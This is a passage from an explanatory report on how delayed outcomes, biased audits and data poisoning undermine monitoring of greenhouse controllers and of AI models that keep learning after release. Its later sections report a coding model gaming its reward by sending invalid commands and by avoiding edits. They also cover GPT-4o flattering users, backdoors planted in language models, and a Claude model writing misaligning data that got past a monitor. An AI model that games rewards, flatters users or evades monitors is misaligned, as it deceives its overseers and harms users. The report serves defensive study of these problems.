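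These detectors calculate their statistics only from cases whose true outcome has arrived. Prati and de Faria explain that if every outcome takes equally long to arrive and none goes missing, the statistics are merely out of date. A detector that tracked yield forecasts made at planting would describe the model as it was 40 days earlier.

Detectors also discard old cases, often by keeping only the latest W of them. If W is no larger than the delay, the window never contains a verified case. Prati and de Faria calculate how large it has to be:

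W ≥ Δ + ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p))

Here Δ is the delay, p is the share of cases of the kind the detector needs, such as faults, and δ is the accepted probability that the window contains no verified case of that kind. Suppose a monitor makes one judgement a day, the true outcome is known 40 days later, and 5% of days have a sensor fault. The window then has to cover 99 days, more than two lettuce crops, for a 95% chance of containing at least one verified fault.

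The formula assumes that cases are independent, but a faulty probe usually stays faulty for days or weeks. When Prati and de Faria simulated rare events that came in bursts, 58% of the 60-step windows contained none. The formula for independent events predicted less than 1%.

Some outcomes also arrive sooner than others. In one simulated run, positive cases took 60 steps to confirm and negative cases took 5. As a result, the model appeared to catch 86% of positive cases when only verified cases were counted, but it actually caught 71%. Across 200 runs of a related test with the same delays, the average error was almost zero, so the single run is weak evidence of a general bias.

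*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* tested a common change detector on an artificial data stream that changed halfway through. The detector performed well only if the true outcome was supplied for more than 25% of cases and the typical delay was under 200 cases. Otherwise it missed the change or reported it after the model had recovered. A greenhouse that gets one harvest weight for 3,840 decisions is far outside this range.

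Other detectors use only the inputs. They typically measure how much the current data differ from an earlier reference period, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a set level. The active-learning researchers switched to such a detector, which caught the changes promptly regardless of the delay. In a greenhouse, it wouldn't have to wait for the harvest, but it would react to normal canopy growth as well as to false probe readings. Shinohara and colleagues proved that no test of an unprotected record can certify it as clean.

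### Checks that depend on the monitor

A more serious distortion arises when the model's decisions determine which cases people check. Suppose staff take a thermometer into the greenhouse only when the monitor raises an alarm. Over several years there are 100 weeks with a faulty probe, and the monitor raises an alarm in 60 of them. Staff find those 60 faults but never check in the other 40 weeks, so their records show a detection rate of 100% when the true rate is 60%.

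Random audits can correct for missed faults. If 40 faults were missed in the quiet weeks, staff who also check a randomly chosen 10% of those weeks will find about four. Multiplying by ten gives the right total. The estimate is rough, because finding three or five would change it to 30 or 50.

Prati and de Faria measured both effects in a simulation of their lending example. When 10% of the rejected applicants were audited, estimates from the verified cases alone put the share of bad risks that the model caught 43 percentage points too low. Counting each audited case ten times reduced the average error to 3 points, but individual runs varied by about 14 points.

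Another method fills in each missing outcome with the model's own probabilities, after adjusting them to fit the outcomes that have arrived. This reduced the average error to about 2 points and made the results vary much less. Its weakness against poisoning is that it relies on the model under suspicion. In a test on real card transactions, the unadjusted probabilities gave an estimated F1 score of 0.95 when the true score was 0.01. Adjusting them brought the estimate down to 0.01. The adjustment requires auditing at least some of the cases that would otherwise go unchecked. If outcomes take longer to arrive than the window lasts, the score is based only on the model's own estimates.

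### Choosing what to measure

In active learning, software requests the measurements most likely to improve its predictions, such as the humidity in conditions where those predictions are least certain. Gomes and colleagues note that, to work under concept drift, the requests must continue over time, cover all kinds of conditions and preserve the overall pattern of the incoming data. They also warn that a human expert may answer too slowly, and that the chosen cases may be outdated by then.

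*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* proposes a way to allocate a fixed measurement budget. After detecting a change, the software requests measurements at four times the usual rate, then at half the usual rate until the total matches what the usual rate would have produced. In the tests, the higher rate lasted for 143 cases and the lower one for 857. This improved accuracy considerably without extra measurements. The software also estimated the results it had requested but not yet received, to avoid repeatedly requesting nearly the same measurement.

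Those tests assumed that the requested answers were correct and that nobody was falsifying the data. A poisoned model could choose the wrong measurements to request. After learning a probe's error, it might make wrong predictions with high confidence and so request no measurements to check them. Some audits should therefore still be chosen at random.

### How long harvests take to reveal a loss

Suppose that a fault reduces the yield by 5% and that healthy harvests vary by 10%, measured as a standard deviation. The grower knows the healthy average exactly, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The number of independent harvests needed is

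n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (10/5)² ≈ 25.

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With four harvests a year, as in the 12-week crop with the drifting probe, this would take about six years. *Let-Us Investigate; A Meta-Analysis of Influencing Factors on Lettuce Crop Yields* covers 121 papers in which lettuce took 40 days on average, which would allow nine harvests a year and an answer in just under three years.

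Harvests can vary by much more than 10%, even in a tightly controlled climate. Zabel, Zeidler and colleagues (2020), in *Biomass Production of the EDEN ISS Space Greenhouse in Antarctica*, report yields for four lettuce varieties, each grown for 11 to 15 usable cycles in a container greenhouse lit by LEDs. Their standard errors imply that yields per square metre varied by 26% to 36% between batches, or by roughly 20% to 30% after allowing for different growing times. Even without tampering, batches harvested in June and July produced less than half as much as the best ones.

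In *Closed-Loop Crop Cascade to Optimize Nutrient Flows and Grow Low-Impact Vegetables*, conventionally grown lettuces averaged 255, 232 and 185 grams in three successive tests, a variation of about 16%. The table applies the same formula to these levels of variation.

| Variation between healthy harvests | Harvests needed to detect a 5% loss | 10% loss | 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 7 | 2 |
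| 16% | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 30% | 223 | 56 | 14 |

At four harvests a year, 223 harvests would take more than 55 years. Yield records can expose large losses but are of little use for detecting small ones. A grower could reduce the variation by adjusting for weather, season and variety, but the adjustment would have to use data the attacker could not alter.

The table also understates the number of harvests needed, because growers have to estimate the healthy average from past harvests. If they compare equal numbers of harvests from before and after the fault began, they need about 50 of each where the table gives 25. If the fault was already present during the earlier harvests, the comparison would show no loss.

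### What weekly audits can find

Manual audits can find a fault much faster because they measure the cause directly. Suppose that a greenhouse has five temperature probes and one is wrong throughout a 12-week crop. Each week a worker picks a probe at random and compares it with a calibrated thermometer, so each audit has a 20% chance of exposing the fault. The chance that at least one of 12 independent audits does so is

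1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%.

With one audit a month, it is only 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

Weekly audits have a 74% chance of finding the fault by the end of week 6. If the probe drifts steadily, correcting it halfway through the crop would prevent three quarters of the lost warmth, but the early audits would be less effective because an error of 0.1 or 0.2 °C may be smaller than the thermometer's own error.

The calculation assumes that the audits are independent. If the worker always uses the same badly calibrated thermometer, every audit will have the same error. If the probe goes wrong only in afternoon sun, audits at 8 a.m. will never find the fault. Checking the five probes in a fixed order would guarantee finding a constant error within five weeks, which makes it better than random choice for ordinary faults. But someone falsifying the readings could predict which probe will be checked next.

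### Why 25 bays are not 25 harvests

A large grower might hope to collect 25 harvests at once from 25 bays. This doesn't work if the same learned model controls them all, because they share its errors as well as the weather and often the seed. If the yields of m bays have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent harvests. With 25 bays and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Even a thousand bays would be worth less than two, because adding bays averages out only the variation that is peculiar to each one.

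Plant scientists face the same problem with growth chambers, and call plants that share a chamber pseudo-replicates. *Assessing plant performance in the Enviratron* describes a possible experiment with 112 plants in eight chambers, each with a different climate. Even with that many plants, researchers couldn't tell the effect of a climate from a peculiarity of its chamber, because each climate has only one chamber.

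Comparing bays run by the same poisoned model also doesn't show how the crop would have grown under another controller. The Wageningen trial allowed a comparison between controllers but had only one compartment for each type of control. Proper replication is expensive because it takes many chambers. According to *The Importance of Testing Multiple Environmental Factors in Legume–Insect Research*, even four replicates of an experiment that varies temperature and carbon dioxide would need 16 chambers, and such experiments often have too few units to detect real effects.

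### Tested and proposed defences

The main defences differ greatly in how much evidence supports them. The table lists the most relevant test of each. Nobody appears to have tested any of them against poisoning over a real growing cycle.

| Defence | Most relevant test |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | Field data from ship motors with simulated faults, no attacker |
| Protected data and Secure DeePC | Simulated pendulum with falsified records |
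| Hand-held instruments | Routine use against ordinary faults |
| Crop growth seen by camera | None for tampering, though plant traits have pointed to a faulty sensor |
| Limits on controller changes | Simulated lettuce crops, no attacker |
| Robust pooling across sites | None reported for greenhouses |
| Saved versions and rollback | Simulated vehicle chargers after poisoning |

### A fixed reference and protected records

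Vakhnovskyi recommends keeping an anomaly model from when a facility opened, separate from the one that retrains. Later false readings can't change the original model, but this approach requires correct sensors on opening day and storage that an attacker can't reach.

Even without tampering, drift gradually makes the reference obsolete, as it did for Tveten and Stakkeland's ship motors. Refitting the reference would restore its accuracy, but the new version would be trustworthy only if the probes were checked first. Between refits, a growing gap is a reason to inspect the greenhouse but doesn't prove tampering.

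Secure DeePC, the repair method from Shinohara and colleagues, doesn't need a fully clean record, as long as some of the sensors' records are protected. DeePC (data-enabled predictive control) plans directly from recorded stretches of the process rather than from equations fitted to the log. It looks for a mixture of past stretches that matches the latest readings, then uses the same mixture to predict what will happen next, so false records lead directly to false predictions.

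Secure DeePC begins by ignoring all unprotected records and planning with the protected ones alone. It adds small random changes to its commands so that the live readings soon cover enough different situations. From these readings it learns a rule, F, that connects the sensors:

unprotected reading = F × (recent commands and protected readings)

The controller then applies F to the old protected records to calculate what the unprotected sensors should have recorded. It replaces the suspect values with the results and resumes planning with all the sensors.

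Suppose that in live operation, one sensor always reads 1.5 °C lower than a protected one. If the protected log contains three readings of 20 °C, the other log should contain three readings of 18.5 °C. If it contains 18.5, 18.5 and 17.9 °C, the third record is 0.6 °C too low. The real method makes the same kind of comparison using several past readings and commands.

In the simulation of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, Secure DeePC slightly exceeded the speed limit at the start, while it was still ignoring the speed records, and then stayed within all the limits. The random changes were at most 0.0001, compared with a permitted force of 5.

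The proof that the records can be rebuilt exactly assumes that the process is linear and free of noise, that there are enough protected sensors to determine its full state, and that nobody has falsified the live readings. The last assumption is doubtful in a greenhouse, because an attacker who reached the stored readings might also reach the live ones. Shinohara and colleagues leave noise and combined attacks on stored and live readings to future work.

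F has to stay the same between the old log and the live readings, which is harder to ensure in a slow process. A rule learned under a full canopy could give wrong values for the seedling stage, and the resulting mismatch would look like tampering.

### Hand-held instruments and the crop itself

An attack on the network can't reach a thermometer that isn't connected to it. Vakhnovskyi recommends using hand-held instruments during an incident to measure temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, acidity and nutrient strength. They are also useful before an incident if they are accurate enough. The climate stations on his platform are accurate to ±0.1 °C, so a cheap thermometer could easily be less accurate than the probe it is supposed to check. Each measurement covers only one place and moment, and it depends on the person who writes it down, which is a problem if the attacker is an employee.

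Plants can reveal a sensor fault too. In *How well do you know your growth chambers?* (2015), Porter, Evans-Fitz.Gerald and colleagues grew ten broad bean plants in each of eight supposedly identical chambers. Plants in four chambers differed significantly from those in others. In one of these four, carbon dioxide readings averaged 402 parts per million, close to the 390 target and similar to those in most of the other chambers. But carbon isotopes in the leaves indicated that the plants had absorbed a lot of gas from the chamber's supply cylinders. The researchers concluded that the gas analyser was probably faulty and that the chamber had injected more carbon dioxide than its readings showed.

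The plants in that chamber were heavier and had more flowers than most of the others, so a check for poor growth alone would have missed the problem. No single plant trait revealed all four affected chambers, and the researchers never found the cause in two of them. Porter and colleagues recommend regular checks with independent sensors, even though their first clue came from the plants.

Vakhnovskyi suggests automating this kind of check with cameras. If the sensors report ideal conditions but the plants' height, leaf area or colour departs from a growth model, the readings may be false. The equipment already exists. Zabel and colleagues photographed every tray from above and from the side each day, and software checked the pictures for problems. *Multimodal Data Integration for Sustainable Indoor Gardening* (2025) combines the height, width and area of plants with readings from environmental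 sensors. Neither project tested the pictures as a defence against false readings.

Ordinary cameras don't measure crop health or plant stress directly. *Robotic Monitoring of Colorimetric Leaf Sensors for Precision Agriculture* (Koppal, Kagan and Kumar, 2025) proposes a cheap leaf sensor whose optical signal changes with the plant's health, which a small robot reads with a camera. Even a good measurement of growth needs a baseline, since disease or a weak batch of seed can slow growth when every sensor is correct. If the growth model keeps retraining on the false temperature log, it may learn that slower growth is normal at the reported temperature.

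### Speed limits, pooling and saved versions

Vakhnovskyi also proposes limiting how fast the controller's gains may change, with the limit enforced outside the neural network that tunes them. This assumes that the gains were right to begin with and that harmful changes are fast. Slow poisoning can stay within the limit. Mallick and colleagues' lettuce controller, for example, could change each parameter by at most 5% per crop. A parameter that rose by 5% every crop would double in 15 crops, or about 20 months. With weekly changes of the same size, it would double in 15 weeks. The limit gives auditors time to find the fault, but it also slows adaptation to real changes.

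Companies that combine models from several sites can use robust pooling, which limits the influence of extreme values. Suppose models from five greenhouses estimate that one unit of heating warms the air by 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.90 °C. The one extreme estimate raises the average to 0.58 °C, but the median is still 0.50 °C. Vakhnovskyi recommends more elaborate methods with the same aim, including Krum and FLTrust, and states that no indoor-farming platform uses this kind of pooling.

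Pooling methods that rely on agreement between sites work only if most sites are correct and reasonably similar. A greenhouse in an unusual climate may report a correct reading that the method would discard as an outlier. The method could also miss a false report that is close to the others, or a fault that most sites share because they use the same model of probe.

Operators can replace a poisoned model with an older saved version. In Haider and colleagues' simulation of poisoned vehicle chargers, this was much faster than unlearning, but it required a copy from before the attack. Vakhnovskyi advises all growers to keep offline backups. In the earlier example of weekly audits, the probability that a fault goes undetected through k audits is 0.8ᵏ, which falls below 5% after 14 audits. A grower who wants a 95% chance of still having a clean version would need copies going back at least 14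 weeks, or 14 months if the audits are monthly.

An old model also lacks what the system has learned from true readings since that model was saved. A version from the seedling stage would control a full canopy badly until it caught up. If the false readings stay in the training log, the next update would bring the error back even after the model is restored.

### Finding when the poisoning began

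Rolling back the model and removing false data both require a date for when the false readings began. The best evidence is usually the last hand measurement that agreed with the affected probe and the first that did not. The worker has to record which probe each measurement checked, because a correct reading from another probe doesn't help date the fault in this one. If the worker checks one of five probes at random each week, the previous check of the faulty probe will be about five weeks earlier on average. Discarding everything since then would remove some good data, but keeping it risks training on false readings.

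A slowly growing error makes even this range uncertain, because the probe may have passed its last check while the error was still too small for the thermometer to detect. In that case, the date when the readings became harmful is more useful than the date of the first false reading.

Under its strict assumptions, Secure DeePC could show when the record was false and by how much, by comparing each stored reading with its rebuilt value. Other independent records may help narrow the range of possible dates. For example, a monthly fuel bill that doesn't fit the logged temperatures could place false readings within that month, and daily photographs could show roughly when growth slowed. Leaf isotopes can show that a chamber received gas from a different source, but Porter and colleagues' measurements did not date the change.

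### Saving the crop and what cannot be undone

The greenhouse has to keep running during the investigation because, according to Vakhnovskyi, a greenhouse without climate control in summer can reach lethal temperatures within an hour. He recommends cutting the outside connections, leaving the local control loops running, switching the affected systems to manual and sending staff in with hand-held instruments. If a controller has learned from false readings, manual operation also stops it from acting on what it has learned.

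Growers can make up for some losses by harvesting later. After 12 weeks, the drifting probe had left the crop about 50 degree-days short. If the crop normally gains 15 degree-days a day, that is a little over three days of growth. At the end of week 6, the shortfall was 13 degree-days, or less than one day of growth. A grower who discovered the error then could correct the probe and harvest slightly later, though the delay may cost money if a buyer expects a fixed date.

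Other damage is permanent for that crop. Heat can make pollen fail, and flowers that have already missed pollination won't produce fruit even if the greenhouse is cooled afterwards. Excess humidity can start a fungal infection that continues after the air is dry again. Light at the wrong time can disrupt flowering within a few nights in plants that need long nights to flower. Restoring the model from a backup doesn't help these plants, and the grower has to decide whether the remaining harvest is worth the cost of heating or replant.

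## What the findings imply for AI that keeps learning after release

Software companies now run learning loops much like the greenhouse's. They release a model, collect data about how people use it, and use that data to change the model or the notes it works from. Users write much of this data, so someone can corrupt it without a false sensor. How far the greenhouse findings apply depends on which features the two kinds of system share.

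### How released models learn in 2026

The most direct way for a released model to keep learning is further training. The coding-software company Cursor did this with Tab, a model that suggests code while a programmer types. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

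*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions in a day.

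A software agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps, can store memory without changing its weights by writing notes to files and reading them in later sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* cites Netflix, whose agents carry human corrections from one session to the next, and Rakuten, which reports 97% fewer first-pass errors.

In May 2026 Anthropic added a process called dreaming to its Claude agents (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). It reviews an existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new memory and keeps the old one (The Decoder, *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*). Developers can approve the changes first or let them take effect automatically.

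Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also describes feedback on completed tasks. A developer describes a good result, a separate grader compares the agent's work with that description, and the agent tries again if something is wrong. This raised task success by up to 10 percentage points in the company's tests. The correction lasts only for that task unless a lesson from it is saved in memory. Composer's training makes feedback more permanent because users' reactions change the model's weights.

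### A baseline that moves with the data

The weekly refitted reference in the drifting-probe example failed because each refit absorbed the previous week's error. A company that compares each new model only with its predecessor runs the same risk. Suppose the company blocks any update that lowers a test score by more than 0.5 points, and each update lowers the score by 0.05 points. With an update every five hours, the model loses 7.2 points in 30 days but passes all 144 comparisons. Comparing each update with a fixed copy from the first day would block the eleventh update, after a little over two days.

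A fixed comparison is easier to maintain for software than for a greenhouse. The greenhouse's reference model went out of date because the canopy grew, whereas a programming problem from January usually has the same correct solution in June. But the work that users bring changes, so the old test covers less and less of it, even though the test stays valid. If the company updates the test with recent sessions, the baseline is no longer fixed.

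Memory can drift in the same way. If each round of dreaming starts from the memory the last round produced, a mistaken note can survive many rounds. Keeping old versions helps only if somebody compares the new memory with one from several rounds earlier.

### Data that the model helps to choose

In one documented case, a model called Composer influenced what it learned from. The developers at first discarded training examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Composer then learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it received no negative reward for those failures. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

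In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Editing rates would have fallen sharply if the developers hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Neither case involved an attacker, but both resemble problems that poisoning exploits. The water-treatment detectors, for example, retrained only on data that had caused no alarm, so what they had already learned determined what they could learn next. An agent's memory could limit its learning in the same way. If the memory contains a mistaken note that a method doesn't work, the agent may stop trying the method, and later sessions won't reveal the mistake, just as lenders don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

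### Outcomes that arrive after the next update

A delay is harmless to a learner that waits for it. The more useful quantity is the number of updates that happen before the outcome is known:

updates before the outcome ≈ verification latency ÷ time between updates

| Learner and outcome | Time between updates | Time until outcome | Updates before outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse model, harvest after 12 weeks | 1 week | 12 weeks | 12 |
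| Composer, user's response to an edit | 5 hours | Within 1 hour | 0 |
| Composer, hypothetical bug found after 30 days | 5 hours | 30 days | 144 |

Composer is therefore safer than the greenhouse if success is measured by whether users keep its edits, which is known almost at once. It is much less safe if success is measured by security, because a flaw in an edit may stay unknown for months. Jackson and colleagues expect the quick feedback to become rarer too. As agents take on longer tasks in the background, users may return only every few hours or less often, although they will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

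Late outcomes are easier to trace to their causes in software than in a lettuce crop. A log can record which version of the model wrote each line of code, whereas the crop's harvest weight is a single result of all the decisions made while it grew.

### Copies, replays and rollback

A company can run an old and a new model on identical requests, then give each to thousands of randomly chosen users. Growers can't repeat a crop in this way. Suppose that an update raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 1.2%. With the same standards as in the harvest calculation, the company needs

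n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.012 × 0.988) / 0.002² ≈ 34,000

independent answers from each version. A popular service can collect that many quickly, while a lettuce grower gets about nine harvests a year. But the calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a bad answer soon after the model gives it.

Memories are also simpler to roll back than weights. Anthropic logs which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version. Once someone finds a false note, they can easily look up its date. A fault in the weights is harder to trace, because a training cycle combines the effects of billions of tokens. The company can still restore an old copy of the model, but it has to know which copies predate the problem.

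Rolling back a model doesn't reverse what people have already done with its output. Insecure code stays in customers' products, and someone who acted impulsively on the model's advice has still done so. A greenhouse's controller can also be restored from a backup, though this doesn't recover a lost crop. The lost crop is therefore a difference between the two kinds of system only if the comparison ignores what people did with the model's output.

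### Checks without physical laws

To pass as real, a false temperature reading has to agree with the heating, the weather and the humidity, because energy is conserved. No comparable law constrains text, so a false sentence about a company's finances can be as fluent and consistent as a true one, and checking it requires an outside source.

Some kinds of output can be partly checked by other means. Code can be run and tested, and proof-checking software can verify a mathematical proof. But a program can pass its tests and still be insecure. Physical laws are only a modest help in the greenhouse too, since a slightly cold room doesn't violate them.

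### Poisoning experiments on language models

Kloft and Laskov's limit offered some reassurance when honest data greatly outnumbered false data. Experiments on language models make this harder to rely on.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor, whatever the model's size. The largest training set had more than 40 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of it. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

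The rule may not be general. In experiments reported in the forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, doubling both the poisoned and the clean data made the attack no more effective, which suggests that the share of poisoned data mattered there. Larger models are not reliably safer either, since *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible to harmful fine-tuning data.

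Clean data can even strengthen a poison. The simplest demonstration in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. After training, the researchers added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7s. When they also trained it on 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%.

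In the poisoned images, the network could learn to associate the label 7 with either the shapes of the digits or the patch. The clean images showed the same shapes with their correct labels, so only the patch could explain the 7s. Adding clean images of the other digits instead didn't resolve this ambiguity, and it lowered the rate to 6.2%.

The same thing happened in a language model. The researchers told one copy of the model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, it answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Longer training on the original lists had no such effect.

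Screening a batch of data by itself can give the wrong answer, because the batch's effect depends on what else is in the training set. Clarke and colleagues tested small models with poisoned data they built themselves, and didn't test models that learn from one batch after another. Still, a company that adds each week's user data to an older log would have some reason to test the model trained on the combined data as well as the new batch.

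An attacker may also be able to write harmful data that passes screening. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, so that it behaved against its developers' intentions. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by letting it practise against the monitor, and monitoring is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, a filter can't discard all fiction, because many honest users ask for stories.

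The closest experiment to learning after release is *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), in which an attacker with an ordinary user account could write prompts and rate the answers but not edit them. Training on this feedback could make a model repeat invented facts, write insecure code and produce false financial news, even in contexts unlike the attacker's prompts. The attack took hundreds of interactions.

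In another test, a stronger attacker could insert false examples directly. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A company that checked only the general score would have seen nothing wrong.

These experiments used simulated feedback logs and models with 7 billion parameters. In the main fictional-fact tests, a tenth of the training examples were poisoned, which would be a very large share for one user of a popular service. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports a less alarming result for preference training with the same poisoned share. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answers on nearly all the poisoned examples, but that preference carried over only partly to new prompts.

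None of these poisoning experiments followed a model through repeated updates in which its own answers influenced the next batch of data. The live systems do learn repeatedly, but the published accounts of their failures involve no attacker.

| Source | How the model learned | Continual learning? | Attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Training from scratch, plus fine-tuning tests | No | Simulated |
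| Clarke and colleagues | One round of fine-tuning | No | Simulated |
| Balcells Obeso and colleagues | Fine-tuning of a research model | No | Simulated |
| Hillel and colleagues | Training on a simulated feedback log | No, but imitates one update of a live service | Simulated |
| Jackson and colleagues | Repeated training on real users' responses | Yes | None |

Claims about poisoned memory need separate evidence, because a false note changes what an agent reads but not its weights. Developers can open the memory file and delete the note, which they can't do with a backdoor in the weights. But a false note can take effect in the next session, without any training.

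### The case for testing and rollback

Composer's developers caught both ways it avoided bad rewards, and they test every version before release. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users, who complain when their code doesn't work, than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. The developers treat each case of cheating as a bug report.

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how quickly a company can reverse a bad update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which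 took around 24 hours. In a slower process, such as growing a crop, the grower would be very unlikely to notice a problem by the fourth day.

The poisoning experiments also favour the attacker, who often controls a large share of the data or can practise against the defence. A real attack could fail at many more points if the company runs several independent tests, starts with a small release and keeps saved versions.

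### The case that tests miss late harms

The same episode supports the opposite view, because the GPT-4o update had passed its tests. The offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

One reason the trial missed the flattery is that it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, the error affects both the training and the test. A greenhouse operator has the same problem when checking a temperature forecast against the probe that supplied its data. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the flattery, so the ratings were probably not the whole cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on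 short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Tests of one version of a model also can't certify the next. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers. Two models can answer every question identically and still behave very differently after the same update.

A toy model that multiplies its input by two numbers, w₁ and w₂, shows why. Both versions below output 1 when the input is 1. Each then takes one gradient step on an example where the right answer is 1.1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss.

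| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Answer before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer after the update | 1.02 | 2.00 |

No list of questions could have told A and B apart beforehand. The researchers deliberately built language models with a hidden weakness of this kind. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and refusal of harmful requests, then misbehaved after a single update on harmless data. This proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. The result is a good reason to test after every update, as Composer's developers do, rather than to give up on tests.

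Testing after the update can still miss poisoning. Clarke and colleagues' language model answered in German only when the prompt mentioned Michael, so a test without that name would have missed the behavior. Pass rates can also miss gradual change, as with the classifier that kept perfect accuracy until it was halfway to the attacker's target.

User complaints may fill some of these gaps, but they depend on people noticing the harm and knowing where to report it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with the online marketplace eBay, found that current feedback tools are often hard to find and use unclear terms. Even with a good tool, users can't report a security flaw that nobody has discovered.

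Fast rollback adds little in such cases. The time during which a bad version does harm is roughly

time until the harm is visible + time to recognise it + time to roll back.

If a harm becomes visible only after 90 days, cutting the rollback from a day to an hour shortens the total by about 1%.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Good evidence supports frequent testing and rollback for harms that users or developers notice within days. The published cases don't show whether these measures also work for harms that take months to appear, because most describe problems that somebody found quickly, and companies can't report slow problems they missed.

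A company could get the most direct evidence by keeping a random group of users on a fixed model for six months or more while the others receive every update. It could then compare outcomes that a trial of a few days would miss, such as security flaws in the finished code or the number of projects that users had to redo. The group would have to be large if the harms were rare, and its members would miss improvements, which is a serious drawback when models improve quickly.

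Companies could also have experts examine the results of a random sample of old tasks, without knowing which model version did each one, and then check whether the tests at the time had flagged the versions that did badly. Sampling only the tasks that drew complaints would repeat the mistake of checking greenhouse probes only after an alarm.

A third kind of evidence could come from planted faults. One team would add harmless but recognisable faults to the training data of an isolated copy, let it learn through many updates, and withhold some outcomes for weeks. A second team would look for the faults with its usual tests, without knowing what they were. If it found all of 59 independently planted faults before the late outcomes arrived, its miss rate for faults of that kind would probably be below 5%, because a team that missed 5% of them would have just under a 5% chance of finding all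 59 (0.95⁵⁹). If it regularly missed faults that the late outcomes then exposed, faster testing of the same kind would not be enough, and the company would have to update less often or wait for the outcomes before training on the data.
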